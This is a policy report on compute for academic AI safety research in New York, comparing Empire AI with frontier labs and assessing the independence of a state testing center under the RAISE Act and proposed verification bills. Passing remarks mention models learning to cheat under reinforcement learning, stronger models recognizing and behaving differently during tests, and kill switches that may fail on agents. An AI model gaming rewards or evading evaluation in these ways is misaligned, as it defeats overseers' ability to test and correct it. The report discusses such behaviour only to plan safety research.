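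Few papers report GPU-hours, so these studies may not be typical. Still, it is fairly clear that work on an existing model usually fits into one or two small grants, while training language models from scratch needs several, or a decision by the university to support the work on a larger scale.

Some training studies need much more computing than several grants provide. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from training data makes an open-weight model's safeguards harder to undo. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models was trained on about 500 billion tokens, which takes roughly 14,500 H100-hours by the rule. The computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000. At the commercial price of about $4 per GPU-hour implied by Harrison's estimate, that would buy 119,000 hours, or 17% of an institution's yearly share of Empire AI. Both figures would be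 higher at a lower commercial price.

### How far behind the frontier labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. By that measure, Alpha and Beta together are equivalent to about 900 H100s.

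| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI had nearly 2,000 times as much computing as Empire AI has now. OpenAI's chips could deliver Empire AI's yearly output of 6.3 million SUs in under four hours. The table's ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they use, but even the lowest figure is about 600 times Empire AI's total.

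The gap has almost certainly grown since then. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, about $109 million a day, Anthropic spends as much as Empire AI's total announced funding in about five days.

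Labs use much of their computing to serve customers, but the rest is still far more than Empire AI provides. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Gan calculates from one lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of the lab's computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Neither figure shows how much went to safety. But if OpenAI had given safety research 1% of its chips at the end of 2025, its safety researchers would have had about 19 times the computing that Empire AI provides for all fields of research combined.

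### What the gap rules out

No state program can currently run controlled training experiments at frontier scale. To find out whether Tice and colleagues' result depends on model size, for example, academics would need to train a frontier-sized model at least twice, with different data each time. Even Olmo 3, whose largest version has only 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop. Alpha and Beta together would need about 16 months to supply that much computing, with no other projects running. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of those hours went to trial runs, failed runs and other development rather than to the final models.

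Academics can train a series of small models to see whether an effect grows or shrinks with size. This is often sensible, but it can miss a behavior that appears only in very capable models. For example, researchers can learn little about how a stronger model behaves during tests by studying one too weak to recognize that it is being tested.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is also mostly out of reach. It matters for safety because a model rewarded only for correct answers may learn to cheat. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, this stage took about 95,900 GPU-hours, mainly because the model had to write very long answers to learn from. A university could fit seven such runs into its yearly share if it used the share for nothing else. A simpler stage, in which the same model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took 661 GPU-hours, about a third of a first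 grant. Researchers can study some kinds of safety training on fairly large models, but would need to use mostly small ones for reinforcement learning.

Much interpretability and evaluation research isn't affected by the gap, because someone else has already paid to train the models. Researchers can download the weights and use a few GPUs to look for signs of deception, test safeguards, or plant a flaw and try to find it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two H200 GPUs.

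Researchers can also download models that are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A university with one two-thousandth of OpenAI's computing can therefore study models that are only months behind, as long as companies keep releasing them. More GPUs wouldn't settle how well the results apply to a particular closed model.

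Interpretability researchers have often studied models much weaker than the best open-weight models available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. They suspected that this was partly because large models are difficult to run. The survey is from 2024, so the habit may have changed.

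### Sharing one copy of a model

A shared inspection service, such as Northeastern University's NDIF, removes much of that difficulty. Many people can safely use one copy of a model at once because each experiment changes the model's calculations temporarily, without altering the stored original. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, let researchers run any code on a model, which made the model riskier to share, so each user needed a separate copy.

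Researchers who use NDIF save computing time mainly because they don't have to load the model themselves or keep it idle between experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama on their own server, loading the model took about six seconds and the experiment took a third of a second. Loading time grows with the model's size, but the delay from sending an experiment to NDIF stays about the same, so in their tests NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

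Idle time uses more of an allocation. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters and needs 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a private copy takes two of Alpha's H100 servers, or 16 GPUs. A researcher who kept it loaded for a 40-hour week would use 640 SUs, almost a third of a first grant, even if the experiments took only ten minutes. Ten researchers sharing one copy would use 640 SUs in total, instead of the 6,400 they would use with private copies.

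Sharing saves much less when a job keeps the GPUs busy by itself. The billion-token recording needs the same arithmetic wherever it runs, and on a shared service it would hold up other users. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), runs requests in the order they arrive, for example. Sharing also doesn't help researchers who need to train a whole model, so they need their own allocation. A shared service is usually better for running hundreds of short experiments on a very large model.

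A service also has to decide which models to keep loaded, because a loaded model takes up memory even when nobody is using it. Argonne National Laboratory's inference service offers about 35 models but keeps only about ten loaded, and requests for the others go into a queue (Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*). NDIF lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama among its models and can load others on demand, including checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). If the developer has released checkpoints, a researcher can use them to look for when a behavior appeared without paying for the training run.

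NDIF is free and open to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. That seems to include staff at a safety nonprofit, who can't apply to Empire AI. NDIF's models run on Delta, the Illinois machine that the state helped pay for, so Illinois has already contributed to interpretability research well beyond its own universities.

New York could do the same. Keeping a trillion-parameter model loaded on eight Beta GPUs all year would use about 140,000 SUs, or 2.2% of Empire AI's annual capacity. Sharing one copy would save computing if researchers would otherwise keep private copies loaded for more than 8,760 hours in total, such as 36 projects needing 250 hours each. NDIF's software is free for anyone to install. Columbia's list of Empire AI guides has no entry for a service of this kind, so researchers there presumably have to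 load their own copies.

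## Whether state-funded testing is independent

The Binghamton center is meant to give New Yorkers test results that don't depend on trusting AI companies. That only works if nobody with a stake in the results can change them. The center's researchers need to be independent of the companies they test, the center's donors, the state government and Nvidia, which makes the hardware. There is no public evidence that any of these has interfered, but there has been little to interfere with because the center has not yet published a test.

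### The companies under test

It would be a breach if a lab gave the center early access to a model on condition that the lab approve the report, or if a researcher tested a company while owning its shares. The center's main protection is that the companies don't fund it. Private testers often have less protection. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the labs can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

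Universities have ties to AI companies too. In November 2025 the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions, began running advertisements against the RAISE Act. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (The Verge), estimated that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The alliance's members included Meta, IBM, New York University and Cornell. Both universities have seats on Empire AI's board, and Greg Morrisett, one of the center's two interim directors, is a dean at Cornell.

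This is weak evidence that the universities opposed the law. Field described their part in the campaign as inadvertent, and none of those The Verge contacted answered in time for the story. However, in a June 2025 letter to legislators, the AI Alliance (2025) claimed to represent "academic experts", among others. Researchers could also have disliked the original bill for their own reasons. The AI Alliance argued that the bill would effectively block the release of the most advanced open-weight models in New York, and university safety researchers can study such models without a company's permission.

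Field also reported more direct ties. Northeastern University's partnership with Anthropic gave 50,000 students and staff access to Claude, and OpenAI funded a journalism ethics initiative at New York University in 2023. A journalism grant gives OpenAI no obvious influence over a computer scientist. A campus-wide deal could matter more, because administrators might worry about losing the service if a professor annoyed the company. Consulting fees and shares are probably the bigger risk, and outsiders can't easily see them unless the center publishes each affiliate's financial interests.

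### Donors

A donor would compromise the center's independence by choosing which company it tests, seeing results early or withholding money after an unwelcome finding. Tom Secunda, who led the group behind the center's $30 million gift, also chairs the board of Empire AI. Governor Hochul's office calls him the board's "independent Chair". In corporate governance, that usually means the chair isn't one of the organization's executives, but such a chair can still have an interest in its decisions.

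The most likely conflict is over computing time. If the center asks for a reserved share of Beta, the board's chair will have an interest in giving time to a project he funds, leaving less for researchers at other universities. He could deal with this by staying out of the decision. His conflict over test results looks smaller, since Bloomberg, the company he co-founded, is not a frontier lab.

The other donors are harder to judge because the January announcement doesn't name them. If one of them held a large stake in Anthropic, readers of a report on Claude would want to know. The announcement also doesn't state whether the money arrives all at once or in installments that the donors could stop.

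People who provide equipment can also have influence. Empire AI (2025) called the processors in its first machine, Alpha, a "generous gift" from the Simons Foundation, but the law firm Loeb (2024), which helped draft the agreements, described a loan. The loan may since have become a gift. If it hasn't, the foundation could presumably ask for Alpha back, though this matters less now that Beta supplies three-quarters of the computing time.

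### The state government

According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), the interim directors will bring together more than 80 scientists "at the Governor's direction". The direction here concerns recruiting, and a governor who funds a center can reasonably tell it to get started. Her staff would breach the center's independence if they picked the companies to test, asked researchers to soften a finding or delayed a report until after an election.

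Hochul's office could have reasons to do so, because she is courting AI companies while regulating them. In January she announced that ElevenLabs, a London-based AI company, would invest $33 million in research and development in Manhattan, Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) reported. The state is also a customer of the AI industry. Its employees have trained on a tool that runs on Google's Gemini, according to GovTech, so a bad result for Gemini could embarrass the officials who chose it.

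Political pressure could also favor harsh findings. Hochul said at the center's launch that New York was "holding big tech accountable", and a report that cleared a company wouldn't help her make that case. Spangler reported that she has also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". If the center found that kill switches don't work on some AI agents, it would have to report this while its main political supporter was promoting them.

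Much of the researchers' protection comes from where they work. New York's governor can't dismiss a professor at Columbia, but she has more influence over Binghamton because she appoints most of SUNY's trustees. The state's $25 million came with a published condition that Binghamton bring its branding closer to SUNY's name and logo, but the announcement mentions no condition that protects the center's findings.

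### Nvidia

The center plans to study hardware security, so its researchers could find a flaw in the Nvidia chips they use. A purchase contract that restricted what they could publish about the flaw would breach the center's independence, as would a discount on the next machine in return for silence. Nvidia also releases its own language models, which the center might want to test.

Nvidia probably has little influence over the existing machines, because it has already sold the chips and doesn't decide who uses them. It will have more when Empire AI buys equipment for Gamma, the permanent center. Empire AI could reduce that influence by inviting competing bids and publishing the contract. It doesn't seem to have published the terms of its earlier purchases. The annual reports that state law requires from 2027 must name Empire AI's private partners, according to the New York State Senate,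 but they needn't include the contracts.

### Published rules

Neither Empire AI nor the center appears to have published rules on conflicts of interest, the choice of tests or researchers' freedom to publish. Empire AI's *Governance* lists the directors and observers. Internal rules may well exist, since New York generally requires nonprofit corporations to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy.

Some of the center's staff will be subject to conflict-of-interest rules set by other institutions. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires people working on behalf of the foundation, which administers research funding for SUNY campuses, to be "free from improper influence". The policy probably covers many of the new hires at Binghamton. An affiliate at Columbia would follow Columbia's policy, so two people working on the same test could be required to disclose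 different things.

The state has been stricter with other programs. START-UP NY gives tax breaks to businesses that work with campuses, and the New York State Senate's *Conflict of interest guidelines* (2014) requires every participating campus to adopt a policy against officials using their positions for private benefit. Such a policy wouldn't stop a governor's aide from asking for a report to be delayed. The draft bylaws of the Clarkson AI Institute, at a university in northern New York, come closer to preventing such interference because they protect the freedom to "criticize, test, and transform AI systems".

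### What the RAISE Act does for the center

The RAISE Act that takes effect in January is a rewrite of the bill the Legislature passed in 2025. A person familiar with the negotiations told Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) that Hochul's changes removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm. The new text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). (This is the version from January 2026. Later bills cite the same section numbers, so the enacted law is probably very similar.)

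The act exempts colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts the Empire AI consortium and institute completely. These exemptions have little practical effect at present, because the act covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. At about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations per service unit, training one would take Empire AI 70 million service units, or 11 years of its entire output. The exemptions could still reassure a university team that retrains a very large open-weight model, since the act counts both the original training and later changes toward the threshold.

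The act exempts researchers from duties but doesn't entitle the center to test a company's model. As under California's SB 53, large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators, but a company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The act makes voluntary access a little easier, because giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A lab can therefore let the center test an unreleased model without first publishing the report that the act requires at release.

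The center's access to companies' filings is also uncertain. Each quarter, companies send DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. DIGIT must restrict these summaries to authorized personnel, but it may pass them to other "governmental entities". Binghamton might qualify because it is a state university, but Columbia and Cornell Tech, where the interim directors work, probably wouldn't. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from the safety frameworks they publish, so researchers without access to the originals may be unable to check some of the promises in them.

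### What the verification bills would add

In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require outside checks. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), every large frontier developer would have to hire a third-party verifier each year. The verifier would report on

- whether the company had followed its own safety framework;
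- where the framework was too vague to check properly;
- whether the company had removed only what the law allows from its published documents;
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings.

The verifier would see all of the company's filings with DIGIT, its unredacted documents and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. That might include access to the model, though the bill doesn't specify this. DIGIT would have to define the required level of access by July 2028. The verifier would publish a summary of its report, and DIGIT or the attorney general could inspect the full version.

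The company would choose and pay the verifier, but couldn't make payment depend on the result. Until 2029, it could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT, which would consider their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest. DIGIT could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time.

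The bill wouldn't give the Binghamton center access unless a company hired it. Even then, the center might not qualify. The bill defines a verifier using the RAISE Act's definition of a "person", which covers nongovernmental organizations, and Binghamton is a state campus. A private university such as Columbia could more easily take the work, but it would then depend on the company for payment.

The New York State Assembly's version, from July, has the same text. If neither bill passes by the end of December, when the two-year legislative term ends, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

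### The center and the verifiers compared

Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence, which is a useful standard for judging both arrangements. Contributors to their paper include people from AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. Some of the contributors' organizations assess AI systems themselves, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but the paper's standards are strict.

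| Standard | New York's center | Verifiers under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties are public | Lead donor named, others not; no published disclosure rule found | No financial stakes allowed before 2029; DIGIT considers conflicts afterward |
| Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | Companies don't appoint the center | Companies choose, from an accredited list after 2029 |
| Waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry, in both directions | No published rule found | DIGIT may impose one on people leaving for industry |
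| Auditors don't depend on the company for money | Donors and the state pay | The company pays, whatever the result |
| Auditors choose their own methods | No published rule found | The bill sets the questions; DIGIT may set further requirements |
| Deep access to non-public information | No legal right | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials |

The center's funding is more independent of companies than the verifiers' would be, so it could publish a test that no company would have paid for. But the verifiers would have better access to companies, and could discover that one had skipped a safety test it promised to run, which the center might never learn.

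There is a good argument that university researchers are also better protected than testers who work under contract. A tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result and keep their job, while a small testing firm that upsets OpenAI may lose a large part of its income. Having several funders protects Empire AI's researchers too, because a university, a foundation and a state government are unlikely to all want the same finding suppressed.

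This protection is uneven, however. Tenure doesn't cover the postdocs who will probably run many of the tests, and the center's funding is less varied than Empire AI's. A professor with tenure can still lose an API account or a place in the queue for GPUs. If the center wants to examine a closed model's internal activity, it will probably have to sign the same kind of contract as a private tester. Its researchers would keep their jobs if they disagreed with the company over a report, but the contract might prevent them from publishing it.
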